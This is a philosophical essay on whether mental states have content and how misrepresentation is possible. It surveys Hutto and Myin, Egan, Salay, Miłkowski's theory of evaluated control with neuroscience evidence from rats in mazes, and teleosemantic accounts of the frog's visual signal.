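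Matthen's proposal explains how one content could lead to another, but it isn't clear that it explains error. Sally's states could interact as logic requires whether or not p is true, so we would still need a reason to say that, when p is false, the first state is false rather than that it has stopped carrying information. Matthen appeals to biological function to explain error.

### The charge of double standards

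Miłkowski also argues that the Hard Problem is as hard for language as it is for minds that lack language. Nobody has a complete account of truth for English. In 1933 the logician Alfred Tarski defined truth for formal languages, but he repeatedly stressed that his definition doesn't work for natural ones. We can still state truth conditions for simple sentences one at a time. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Miłkowski thinks we can do much the same for simple perceptual states. We accept that sentences can be true without having a complete theory, so the lack of one shouldn't stop us from accepting that perceptual states can be accurate.

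Hutto and Myin could avoid the inconsistency by also denying that sentences have content. That would commit them to *semantic nihilism*, the view that nothing is ever true or false, which nobody can consistently defend as true.

Hutto and Myin answer that a problem can be unsolvable with one set of resources but solvable with another. Their opponents rely on covariance, correspondence and function, while Hutto and Myin also draw on anthropology, developmental and comparative psychology, and social neuroscience. On their view, which they call *relaxed naturalism*, philosophy and science constrain each other, but neither has to reduce to the other.

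This answers the charge of inconsistency, since social practice could in principle supply what selection doesn't, but it leaves open what social practice supplies. Suppose the child calls a fox a dog and her father says, "No, that's a fox." In physical terms, two people make sounds and the child's later sounds change. She learns to respond differently to foxes and dogs, but Hutto and Myin don't think such learning would give an animal's states content. If we say instead that the father judges her statement to be false, we have assumed the content we wanted to explain. Evidence from anthropology doesn't remove this difficulty, because an anthropologist can describe the exchange either way.

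People who correct one another may differ in kind from an animal that learns alone. Hutto and Myin have only sketched how content arose, so they may yet explain the difference. For now, their account is still partly open to the charge, because they haven't shown how it meets the demand they make of others. Relaxed naturalism may also help their opponents. Perceptual psychology is an empirical science too, and its researchers often describe perception as accurate or inaccurate. If anthropologists can appeal to social norms without reducing them to physics, it's hard to see why psychologists can't appeal to accuracy in the same way.

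### Content as a gloss

Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarizes her 2025 book in three claims. Calling a neural state a representation doesn't require any special relation between the state and what it is about. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. People always have practical reasons for ascribing content to it. She calls her view *deflationary* because she accepts that representational vehicles (the neural states themselves) are real but denies that content is essential to them.

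One of her examples is the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of how vision finds edges. An early stage of vision smooths the image and computes how light intensity changes across it. A much simplified version takes a row of intensities, 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, and for each inner point adds the two neighbouring values and subtracts twice the point's own value. The results are 0, 40, −40 and 0. The change from positive to negative marks the jump between the third point and the fourth.

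What Egan calls the *theory proper* specifies the function the system computes, the procedure for computing it and the neural structures involved. It also has an *ecological component*, made up of facts about the animal's normal surroundings, such as the fact that sharp changes in intensity usually occur at the edges of objects. Together these explain how the animal sees where things are. A theorist who adds that a neural state represents an edge is giving a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the computation with the ability she set out to explain.

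The gloss also lets her classify some runs of the process as mistakes. Suppose the border of a shadow produces the jump from 10 to 50. The arithmetic is the same as before. If she glosses the output as *edge of an object*, the system has made a mistake, but if she glosses it as *sharp change in light*, it hasn't. Egan says the same about the frog. A theorist might interpret its internal state as *fly* to explain the frog's place in its environment, *food* to explain how it survives, or *small dark moving thing* to explain how its prey-catching mechanism works.

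Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that a state can represent something even if we can't say exactly what, and that our interests needn't decide what it represents. Some interpretations are much better than others because of how the mechanism works and the system and environment it works in. It also doesn't matter that a similar state might have meant something else in another animal, just as an aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and in what context.

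Egan can accept much of this. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, she says that causal relations between neural states and the world are an essential part of the theory. She calls them objective determinants of content, and the dispute is over whether they determine it fully or do so only together with a theorist's goals. Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that neuroscientists can't identify vehicles without provisionally assigning them contents, so content can't be an addition from outside the theory. Egan answers that a guess about content may help a scientist find a vehicle without being part of the finished theory. That seems right, since scientists often discover things using assumptions they later drop.

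A harder problem for Egan is that if a frog's state means *fly* only relative to someone's explanatory goals, those goals themselves seem to have content. She treats ordinary ascriptions of belief as glosses too, so the theorist's goals would have content only relative to a further gloss, and the regress that threatened derived content would return. She could reply that a theorist's interests consist in what the theorist is disposed to do, and that these dispositions can be described without attributing content. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if the deflationists' arguments are sound, they support Hutto and Myin's view that some cognition has no content. Egan would then need to explain why her own practical talk of content is more than a useful fiction.

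### Accuracy in the science of perception

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that perceptual psychologists explain vision partly in terms of accuracy, which is a reason to take content more seriously. The same light reaching the eye could come from many different scenes. For example, a small object nearby and a large one further away can project the same image. Psychologists want to know how the visual system settles on one of these possibilities and when it gets it wrong. If nothing in the system could be accurate or inaccurate, it's hard to see what they are studying.

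Egan agrees that psychologists describe perception in this way. In her view, they use accuracy to describe the ability they want to explain, but the computation and the ecological facts explain that ability. Burge's evidence therefore doesn't settle the matter by itself, but it does mean Egan has to show that we lose nothing by leaving accuracy out of the explanation.

A 2026 conference abstract, *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content*, argues that we can't look to scientists to tell us which contents are the right ones, because their statements are too inconsistent. Researchers studying the A2 cell in a moth's ear have variously connected its activity with bats' echolocation calls, the risk of predation by bats, and ultrasound. Philosophers could reconstruct what the scientists ought to have said, but they tend to rely on their own theories in doing so. Karen Neander, for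 example, noted that certain neurons in toads are causally sensitive to wormlike shapes rather than to prey, and concluded that they represent wormlike shapes. Her conclusion follows only if content requires causal sensitivity, which is part of the theory she wanted to support.

Whether the state of the moth's A2 cell is in error can depend on how we interpret it. Suppose a loudspeaker in a laboratory plays ultrasound and the cell fires. Its state is accurate if it represents ultrasound, but inaccurate if it represents a bat's call or the risk of being eaten. This dependence on interpretation supports Egan. But if the cell fires in a silent, empty room, its state is in error on all three interpretations. A realist could say that there are objective facts about error in the second case even if nothing settles the first. Burge's point supports this modest realism better than it supports the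 claim that every state has one exact content.

### Whether content has vehicles in the head

Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, accepts that people use representations and that scientists have good reasons to describe neurons as representing things. She objects to what she calls *internal content reduction*, the strategy of explaining content by asking when internal mechanisms function as its vehicles. She mainly criticizes Shea's theory that internal states have content when their correlations or correspondences explain how a system performs its task functions.

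Salay uses Aristotle's distinction between an *efficient cause*, which brings something about, and a *final cause*, which is what the thing is for. We understand a bear's heavy eating in autumn better once we know that it will hibernate. But the eating results from many smaller processes, including responses to temperature and light, and not from a goal of hibernating. When a scientist calls a frog's neurons a fly tracker, she similarly relates their firing to a long pattern involving frogs, flies and survival, but the neurons respond only to what is in front of the frog now. Salay thinks that Shea mistakes this kind of useful description for something inside the frog that makes it act.

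Salay also denies that parts cause wholes to act. A person's lungs don't cause her to breathe, because their expansion and contraction are part of her breathing. Salay thinks neural activity is part of an animal's behaviour in the same way.

Finally, she argues that Shea's requirement of robustness doesn't distinguish systems that pursue goals from those that don't. One image classifier may cope with many kinds of distorted picture, while another with a similar architecture copes with fewer because its training examples were less varied. It would be odd to say that only the first pursues its goal. Conversely, a man may get up to fetch some cake but forget about it when the phone rings. He still meant to get the cake, even though his pursuit of it wasn't robust.

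In Salay's own view, the vehicles of content are words. Members of a community learn to respond to words and correct one another's use of them, and content is the pattern of use that emerges. If a cat hisses at a tree stump, we can say that it has misperceived the stump as a dog. We are then describing the cat's whole response as mistaken, given how it has behaved around dogs, and no state inside the cat is the misrepresentation.

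The argument about causes doesn't seem to refute Shea. He can agree that only physical states cause changes in other physical states, and still say that a state's relation to the world explains why its effects are successful. Parts of a system can also cause changes in other parts. Activity in a rat's brain can precede and cause the movement of its legs, even if both are part of the rat's journey through a maze. Salay's positive view also faces a version of the charge against Hutto and Myin. The sound of a word triggers a response in a listener much as a neuron's firing triggers a response in a muscle, and in each case the content depends on a pattern that extends far beyond the present moment. If words can be vehicles of content under these conditions, Salay needs to explain why neurons can't be.

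Her objection to robustness is more persuasive. A system may reliably reach an outcome only because its training covered many conditions, so reliability alone doesn't show that the system is trying to achieve anything. Shea also requires selection, learning or persistence to have stabilised the outcome, but both of her classifiers were trained.

### What would answer the doubts

To answer Hutto and Myin, a theorist would need to describe, without using any notion of meaning or truth, a fact that makes an internal state correct or incorrect in an animal that lacks language. The account would have to distinguish the state's correctness from the success of the animal's behaviour. A rat with an inaccurate map may find food by luck, and one with an accurate map may starve because somebody has removed the food. The theorist would also need to show that the state's accuracy helps to explain something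 that responsiveness without content does not.

To answer Egan's doubt, a realist would need physical facts that fix a state's satisfaction condition regardless of what an investigator wants to explain. In the moth's case, those facts would have to determine whether the cell is in error when the loudspeaker plays. A realist who thinks content can be partly indeterminate could accept facts that determine less, provided that some cases count as errors on every acceptable interpretation. Either way, the realist would also have to show that content explains something that the theory proper, with its ecological component, does not.

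Salay would need to see a difference within the system between pursuing a goal and merely behaving in a way that fits one. The internal state would have to guide the system's behaviour because of what it represents, and this would have to be more than a pattern an observer finds in the system's history. It would be some evidence of such a difference if the cat could register that the stump was not a dog and change its behaviour for that reason. This wouldn't by itself answer Egan, who could still ask whether the cat had been wrong about a dog, a predator or a dark shape of a certain size.

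## The view that content comes from evaluated control

Suppose the cat that hissed at the tree stump sniffs it, relaxes and walks on. If the cat relaxed because something in it registered that hissing was a mistake, then the cat itself, not only an observer, judged its first response by a standard. Miłkowski (2015), in *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, bases a theory of content on this kind of self-correction. In his view, an internal state has satisfaction conditions if it helps control what an animal does and the animal evaluates whether the state did so properly.

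The theory starts with control. In 1969 the physicist Donald MacKay defined the meaning of a message by its effect on what the recipient is ready to do. Suppose a rat at a junction turns left half the time. One pattern of firing in its brain raises the probability of a left turn to 0.9, and another lowers it to 0.1, so the patterns mean different things to the rat in MacKay's sense. This is true even if somebody picks the rat up before it reaches the junction, because the pattern has still changed what the rat would have done there. Miłkowski also counts thinking as action, so a state can have meaning in this sense even if it affects only later reasoning.

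The vehicle needs only two states to which the system reacts differently. Miłkowski (2020), in *Thinking about Semantic Information*, points out that this requirement is very easy to meet. A garage door that opens on one radio signal and closes on another would meet it. MacKay's definition also makes meaning depend on the recipient. A newspaper report of a murder may make one reader lock the door and another write to a politician, so it means different things to them even though they learn the same fact. The definition explains how a difference inside a system can be control information, but nothing in it makes a message true or false, so it does not explain how the system can be in error.

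### What evaluation adds

Miłkowski therefore also requires that the mechanism can refer to a target, if there is one, identify some of the target's characteristics, and evaluate the information it has about the target. For a rat looking for food, the target might be a food well. The rat might identify the well as being at the end of the left arm and containing chocolate, and would evaluate this information by going there.

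Some philosophers leave the characteristics out and define a representation by its target alone. Miłkowski includes them because they help to explain certain mistakes. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but didn't want to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. Philosophers call this dependence on how a person represents a target *referential opacity*, and Miłkowski thinks that rats show a simple form of it. Two boxes may have the same shape, with only one containing the food a rat is looking for. If the rat mistakes one box for the other and goes to the wrong corner, we can explain its mistake by the characteristics in its map, which fit both boxes.

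To evaluate its information, the mechanism has to compare two sets of characteristics of the same target. An error it can find this way is *system-detectable*, unlike one that only an observer could notice. Miłkowski credits the philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard with the idea that such errors give rise to representation. Bickhard, who argued for the idea at length in 1993, objected to theories on which mental states get their meaning by encoding things in the world, because a code such as Morse has only derived content and needs an interpreter. An expectation about the result of an action doesn't need an interpreter, because the animal can act and find out whether the result occurs.

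Miłkowski describes three ways for a system to detect its own errors. One is to consult independent sources of information, an idea he takes from Dretske. For example, a stick in water looks bent, but running a hand along it shows that it is straight.

Bickhard proposes that a system can also check what one action presupposes about another. When you pick up a cup, lifting your arm presupposes that your fingers have closed around the handle. If your hand comes up too easily, the lift has failed and the presupposition was false.

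Finally, a system can use earlier input to predict later input and compare the two. Somebody who walks downstairs in the dark expecting one more step gets a jolt when her foot meets the floor. Miłkowski calls mechanisms that check predictions about the future *anticipatory*, and the rat is his main example. But two coupled physical systems can fall into a rhythm in which one stays slightly ahead of the other, and neither has to represent anything if neither corrects an error.

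A comparison gives a state content only if it concerns a target. Computers often add an eighth binary digit to each group of seven, chosen so that the number of 1s is even. If interference flips one digit, the number of 1s becomes odd and the computer can reject the group. Miłkowski imagines a robot that checks its raw data with this kind of error-detecting code. The robot would find damaged digits whether or not the data described anything, and we could explain the whole check without mentioning a target. He thinks we should ascribe representations only when a complete explanation of the mechanism has to mention a target.

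A system that can detect errors may miss some of them. If the rat never finds out that it is in the wrong box, Miłkowski would still say that it misrepresented its location.

### The mousetrap and the Watt governor

A mousetrap can't evaluate whether it has fulfilled a desire to catch mice, although we could predict its behaviour quite well by describing it as having one. When the trap closes on somebody's finger, it works exactly as it would for a mouse. No part of it carries the supposed desire in a form that would change because it had caught the wrong thing. If we used the trap as a fallible detector of mice, only we would notice its false alarms.

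The Watt governor, which kept steam engines at a steady speed, is a harder case because it reacts to the results of what it does. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows down. When the engine slows too much, the balls drop and the valve opens again. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as a model of how cognition might work without representations, whereas William Bechtel analysed it in terms of information processing.

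Suppose the engine should run at 100 revolutions a minute, but the belt that drives the spindle is slipping. When the engine runs at 120, the spindle turns only as fast as it should at 100. An engineer with a stopwatch could say that the angle of the arms misrepresents the speed, but the governor will hold the engine at 120 indefinitely. When its input changes, the balls move and the valve follows, but nothing in the governor checks whether its earlier signal to the valve was right. Miłkowski concludes that its states don't represent anything. The thermostat's metal strip would fail to represent for the same reason. So would Cummins's car, because after a crash nothing in the car registers that the card was wrong for the track.

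A more elaborate governor might come closer to passing. It could predict the speed that each valve setting should produce, compare the prediction with the actual speed a moment later, and revise its settings when the two differed. It could then detect that the valve was sticking, for example, instead of just reacting to the change in speed.

### Control without a model

The ordinary governor controls its engine well, so if every good controller must contain a model of what it controls, the governor must contain one too. Miłkowski's 2020 paper cites the *good regulator theorem*, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, as showing that the best possible controller contains a model with the same structure as the thing it controls. Thobani argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the theorem shows much less.

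Let S be the state of the system to be controlled, R the state of the regulator, and Z the outcome, which depends on both. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as good if it minimises the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and larger the less predictable it is. In a regulator that achieves the minimum, any two responses to the same state of S must lead to the same outcome, so the regulator can drop one of them at no cost. The simplest good regulator therefore always responds to a given state of S in the same way. In mathematical terms, R is a function of S, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model.

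But a function can assign the same value to everything. Thobani imagines a golf green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole for any putter angle between 60 and 120 degrees. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator, since the outcome never varies and H(Z) = 0. Its angle is a function of the hole's position, but the angle is the same wherever the hole is, so nobody would call it a model of that position.

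Later theorems in control theory, known as the *internal model principle*, also require that different states of the surroundings correspond to different states of the controller, and that the controller's states follow one another according to a rule. Thobani responds with the example of a bicycle's suspension spring, whose length varies with the height of the ground. On suitable ground the spring meets both requirements, but only because the ground pushes on it at every moment, so we couldn't run the spring on its own to predict the ground ahead.

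A rock can meet the requirements even without this continuous contact. Suppose waves on a beach alternate between high and low. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, and a low one drags it down to the seabed, where it stays. Radioactive decay in the rock acts as a clock, counting the waves from zero. The wave is then high whenever the rock is on the beach and the count is even, or on the seabed and the count is odd. We can group the rock's states this way to match the waves perfectly, much as we could match four neurons to a teapot and the planet Mars.

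Thobani concludes that a real model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its actions. Good control by itself is therefore no evidence of representation. Miłkowski's 2015 theory requires something close to these predictions, and also requires the system to evaluate them.

### A rat at a junction

Miłkowski's main evidence comes from rats in mazes. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place. In 1978 John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed that the hippocampus contains a cognitive map.

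It wasn't obvious that rats navigate by such a map, because they prefer simple visual cues and sometimes fail to reach a goal that a map would have helped them find. But in some experiments rats returned to their starting point in complete darkness, with no smells to follow and no whiskers to feel the walls. According to research that Miłkowski cites, the cells that track the direction of a rat's head become unstable after three minutes in the dark, while place cells stay stable for half an hour longer. He thinks rats use both a map and landmarks, because neither alone seems to account for these findings.

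Researchers can decode a position from place cells by first recording how fast each cell fires at each place. They then find the place whose typical firing pattern best matches a brief stretch of activity. For example, if a cell that normally fires at the food well fires while the rat is still at the junction, the decoded position is the food well.

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, used this method on rats in T-shaped decision tasks. They recorded groups of cells in CA3, a region of the hippocampus. As a rat made its decision, the decoded position swept forward, first down one path and then down the other. Because the sweeps ran mainly ahead of the rat, Johnson and Redish took them to represent future possibilities rather than the path it had just travelled. They saw similar sweeps at other important decisions, such as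 when a rat was recovering from an error.

Miłkowski doesn't think these sweeps are enough to show that the rat represents anything, because something also has to evaluate them. He finds a possible evaluator in the work of Matthijs van der Meer and David Redish, who describe the rat's brain as an *actor–critic* system, a design also used in artificial networks. The actor plans and carries out actions. The critic estimates how much reward to expect and signals whether the result was better or worse. The place cells belong to the actor, and the critic is the *ventral striatum*, a region involved in reward. When the rat stops at a difficult point in the maze, its place cells sweep ahead, and the ventral striatum evaluates the paths.

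According to Miłkowski, the evidence in the 2010 paper is that neurons in the ventral striatum respond both to rewards and to cues that predict them. A critic needs both responses because it has to compare the expected reward with the actual one. Miłkowski acknowledges that other parts of the proposal had no direct support, and that little was known about how an expectation becomes linked to a particular action.

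A 2013 experiment by Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster connects place cells more closely with goals. According to *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, rats in an open arena alternated between searching for food at random and returning to a place where they had recently learned to expect it. The place changed every day, and for most of a session, each trip there had a combination of start and end points that was new to the rat. When a rat was away from the goal, its place cells tended to fire in brief sequences that began at the rat's position and ended at the goal. In an earlier experiment with a two-choice maze, just before well-trained rats chose a path, their place-cell sequences were more likely to follow the correct path than the incorrect one.

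Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences occur during irregular bursts of activity that last 100 to 200 milliseconds, so they may come from a different mechanism than the sweeps. Miłkowski notes that it was unclear whether the ventral striatum evaluates these sequences too.

### Reward prediction error

Suppose a rat's map has food at the end of the left arm. If we count a full reward as 1, the rat expects 0.8 on the left and 0.3 on the right. It turns left and finds nothing. The *reward prediction error* is the reward received minus the reward expected:

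0 − 0.8 = −0.8.

The rat then corrects its expectation by adding the error multiplied by a learning rate. If the learning rate is 0.5, the new expectation is

0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.4.

The rat still expects more on the left (0.4) than on the right (0.3), so it tries the left arm again. It finds no food, so the error is −0.4 and the expectation falls to 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.2, which is below 0.3. On the next run the rat turns right.

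The expectation of 0.8 was control information because it made the rat more ready to turn left. Its target was the food at the end of the arm, and the rat's own critic compared the expectation with what the rat found there. On Miłkowski's account, the empty arm falsified the expectation, and the error signal registered this without an observer's help. However, one could doubt whether comparing two internal quantities amounts to checking a claim about the maze.

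Rewards often come several steps after the choice that led to them. *Temporal-difference learning* deals with this delay by comparing each expectation with the next one as well as with any reward:

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

Here V(sₜ) is the total reward expected from the situation at time t onwards, and rₜ₊₁ is the reward received on the next step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is δₜ and the learning rate is α. When the rat reached the empty food well, the run was over and no further reward was expected, so V(sₜ₊₁) was 0 and the error was the reward received minus the reward expected.

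Now suppose that the rat is at the junction, where it expects 0.5, and steps into an arm where it expects 0.8. It hasn't found any food yet, but if γ is 0.9, the error is

0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22,

so with a learning rate of 0.5 the value of the junction rises to 0.61. In this step, the rat has corrected one expectation by means of another. The correction was an improvement only if the second expectation was closer to the truth, which the rat finds out when it reaches the end of the arm.

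In a 2014 paper, Shea argued that reward prediction errors are representations of other representations. An error of −0.8, for example, would represent that an expectation was too high. Miłkowski disagrees because, on his theory, a representation has to be open to evaluation. If the error signal were a representation, something would have to evaluate it, something else would have to evaluate that evaluation, and so on. He therefore treats only the prediction as a representation, and the error as a physical signal of a discrepancy. He regards the disagreement as mostly terminological.

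### Cached values and models

The rat in the numerical example could have managed without a map, using only two numbers, one for turning left and one for turning right, and a rule for updating them. This is called *model-free* learning, and the stored numbers are called *cached values*. A *model-based* learner also stores what leads to what, and uses this to work out the value of an action when it has to choose.

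Suppose there is chocolate at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rat has always been hungry in the maze, so turning left has a high cached value. One day it arrives well fed but thirsty. If it relies on cached values, it will keep turning left until enough disappointing runs have lowered that value. If it has a model, it can predict chocolate on the left and water on the right, evaluate both given its thirst, and turn right the first time. Van der Meer and Redish call this process *dynamic evaluation lookahead*.

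They also list limits of cached values. These values don't support *latent learning*, in which an animal explores a maze without reward and later uses what it learned to reach food. They are also unavailable in new situations and become unreliable if the world changes faster than the animal learns.

Miłkowski thinks that model-based learning makes a stronger case for representation because its content is richer. A model can be wrong about where an arm of a maze leads, what is at the end of it, or whether the way is open, whereas a cached value can only be too high or too low. Miłkowski quotes the neuroscientists Peter Dayan and Kent Berridge, who call cached values free-floating because they can become detached from any particular outcome. A value of 0.8 for turning left may have come from chocolate, water or an escape from danger, so it is hard to say which facts about the maze would make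 it correct. Shea's claim is bolder because it covers even basic temporal-difference learning. If he is right, every animal capable of such learning has states with content, and few of the higher animals would have the contentless minds that Hutto and Myin describe.

Miłkowski grants that neither correlation nor structural similarity constitutes content, but he thinks similarity may explain the form in which a rat stores its expectations. If a rat in one box relies on its map of another, it will expect food where the other box has it. On Miłkowski's account, this expectation is the content that can be true or false, not the degree to which the pattern of firing resembles either box. When the rat finds no food, its critic can register that the expectation was false.

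### How the rat case has fared

Miłkowski offered his theory as a template whose details experiments would fill in, and accepted that the rat's navigation system might work differently from the way researchers then thought. Later findings support his picture of the map. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded place cells while rats navigated to a goal on a maze that let the researchers test how the cells responded to direction at each choice point. Each cell fired most strongly when the rat headed towards a certain point. These points clustered near the goal and shifted towards its new position when it moved. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) reports that place-cell sequences in the three seconds before an animal set off differed according to where it was about to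 go.

However, animals don't always need the map. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal without a working hippocampus. Miłkowski's theory requires the map to affect what the animal is ready to do, so a successful journey isn't enough to show that the map had this effect.

Evidence published since 2010 suggests that the critic is more complicated than it seemed. In *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation*, Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013) varied the size of the reward that rats could expect for a correct response and, separately, the threat of punishment for an error. Some neurons in the ventral striatum encoded the expected value, while others encoded how motivated the rat was. Activity before a reward may therefore reflect motivation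 rather than a prediction that could be false.

Other regions encode reward too. *The Road Not Taken* reports on recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, made while rats hesitated at a choice point. Activity associated with reward increased after a rat turned to face a new direction, but it didn't distinguish one reward site from another. An expectation this general couldn't be wrong about the left arm in particular. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (2025) supports Miłkowski's view better, because it links reward predictions with activity that the hippocampus and striatum later replay together. Some of the striatal cells fired most in the two seconds before a rat reached a reward site, when it couldn't yet know whether it would get a reward.

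The sweeps have become the most doubtful part of the case, although at first they seemed to grow more impressive. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that hippocampal activity alternated between two upcoming paths in a maze eight times a second. Single cells showed this rhythm most strongly as the rats approached the choice point, as if the rats were considering each option in turn.

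*Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) reports the same alternation in rats that had nothing to choose between. The researchers recorded mainly from the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus, while 16 rats looked for scattered crumbs in a square box. About eight times a second, the decoded position swept outwards from the rat for an average of 22.5 centimetres, at about 24 degrees to one side of where its head pointed. The next sweep usually went to the other side. In sets of three successive sweeps, the direction alternated about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when the researchers shuffled the sweeps. Place cells in the hippocampus made similar sweeps about 19 milliseconds later, so the hippocampal sweeps may originate in the entorhinal cortex.

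On narrow raised tracks, the sweeps extended past the sides into places where the rats had never been and couldn't go. Sweeps also continued during REM sleep. Vollan and colleagues simulated an agent that always sent its next sweep where it would overlap least with recent ones, and its sweeps also alternated between left and right. They suggest that sweeps are an efficient way to sample the surroundings. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* (2025) proposes a simpler mechanism, in which recently active cells become harder to activate.

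A sweep into mid-air is hard to interpret as an expectation, because the rat will never arrive there and no later input can confirm or contradict the sweep. On Miłkowski's theory, such a sweep has no satisfaction conditions unless some other process evaluates it. He also cited the finding that sweeps don't occur when a rat runs on a wheel, which suggests that they depend on the rat going somewhere. But sweeps persist in sleep, which counts against this suggestion.

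The decoding method may explain why earlier sweeps seemed to follow the arms of the maze. Researchers could match activity only with places the rat had visited, so if a sweep went diagonally left over ground the rat had never crossed, the best available match might be the left arm. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) tested this idea in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* by simulating straight sweeps that ignored the shape of a T-maze. When they applied the usual decoding method to the simulated place cells, the decoded sweeps seemed to turn alternately into the left and right arms.

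Nakano and colleagues then reanalysed Vollan's recordings of a rat in an M-shaped maze. The hippocampal sweeps alternated as the rat approached the choice point. They also alternated on the way back, when the correct turn was always the same, and at corners where the rat could go only one way. Matching activity in the entorhinal cortex came about 35 milliseconds earlier. The recordings came from one rat, so the result needs repeating. But if the sweeps alternate where the rat has nothing to decide, their alternation at a junction is poor evidence that it is comparing its options.

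This weakens Miłkowski's evidence more than his theory. The calculation that took the expected reward from 0.8 to 0.2 didn't involve sweeps, and Pfeiffer and Foster's goal-directed sequences are a separate phenomenon. The sweeps seemed to show the rat looking ahead along its map before each choice, which distinguishes a model-based learner from one with cached values. Sweeps may still show this in some conditions. Vollan and colleagues acknowledge that training in a structured maze could align sweeps with paths to a goal, and Nakano and colleagues cite other experiments in which sweeps were biased towards goals or changed with the rules of the task.

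Nakano and colleagues propose a test with a maze shaped like an F, in which both arms branch off to the right. If place cells still alternated between the two arms, a fixed left–right rhythm couldn't explain the alternation. If they didn't, and rats also found the F-maze harder than a T-maze, that would suggest that the brain normally uses the left–right sweeps for planning, whatever produces them. Supporting Miłkowski's theory would also require evidence that the rat evaluates each path, so researchers would have to record from the ventral striatum, or another region that encodes expected reward, during the same runs.

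## The view that content comes from a history of selection or learning

On Miłkowski's theory, a state can be wrong only if it belongs to a system that can check it. Most failures in nature don't depend on a check. A heart that quivers instead of pumping is failing, even though nothing in it registers this. *Teleosemantic* theories explain misrepresentation similarly, by what states of the same kind did in the past. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, the approach began in the mid-1980s with works by Millikan and the philosopher David Papineau, as an alternative to theories that relied on correlation.

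A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping sound and adds weight to the chest, but only pumping is its function. The *etiological* theory of function, which most teleosemanticists accept, explains this by the heart's evolutionary history. Ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped animals to survive and have offspring with hearts. The thumping came with the pumping but did nothing to spread hearts. The theory also explains how a heart can malfunction. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, because damage can't change what earlier hearts did. If its function were whatever it is now disposed to do, it wouldn't have that function and so wouldn't be malfunctioning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, functions in this sense are purely descriptive, and nothing follows from them about what ought to happen.

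Hutto and Myin object that a failing heart isn't false. To answer them, a teleosemanticist needs a function that depends on how things are elsewhere, and Millikan finds one in signals. A beaver that notices danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving wastes energy unless there is danger nearby, so we have to mention danger to explain how diving helped ancestral beavers. That is why, on Millikan's theory, a slap means that there is danger where and when it occurs. If a harmless falling branch makes a beaver slap its tail, the signal is false, even if nothing is wrong with any beaver's eyes, tail or legs. A honeybee's dance has more detailed content, because the length and direction of one part affect how far, and which way, other bees fly to look for nectar.

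A signal's content doesn't have to be what usually accompanies it. Suppose danger is present for only 10 of every 100 of a beaver's tail slaps, a dive uses 1 unit of energy, and staying put when there is danger does harm equivalent to 50 units on average. Over 100 slaps, a beaver that always dives loses 100 units, and one that never dives loses the equivalent of 500. Selection will therefore favour diving even though 90 of the slaps are false alarms. Choosing content by strength of correlation led to readings such as *horse or cow at dusk*, but on the selection view a slap doesn't mean *danger or falling branch*, because falling branches never made diving worthwhile.

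*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* grants that functions derived from selection or learning need no interpreter, but argues that teleosemantics explains only what fixes content in a system that already uses its states as guides, not how a system comes to have such states.

### What the frog's brain represents

When something small and dark moves nearby, whether an insect or a lead pellet, a frog's visual system produces a signal that makes its tongue shoot out. Millikan calls the visual system the *producer* of the signal and the mechanism that moves the tongue its *consumer*. To find the signal's content, she asks what the consumer did for ancestral frogs, which was to feed them, and what had to be true when the signal occurred for the consumer to feed them in the way it usually did. There had to be food within reach. The food didn't have to be a fly, because other edible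 insects would have fed the frog just as well, and its dark color didn't nourish the frog. So the signal means *frog food*, and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

In Karen Neander's view, a perceptual state represents whatever its producer, the visual system, has the function of responding to when it produces that state. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some animals already have, and frogs' visual systems have been sensitive to size, darkness and movement but never to nutritional value. The signal therefore means *small, dark, moving thing*, which is true of the pellet. The frog can still be wrong. A frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, which its visual system doesn't have the function of responding to.

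The visual system also responds to the light that the moving thing reflects, so Neander has to explain why the signal doesn't represent the light. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light because this was a way of responding to the thing, and not the other way round.

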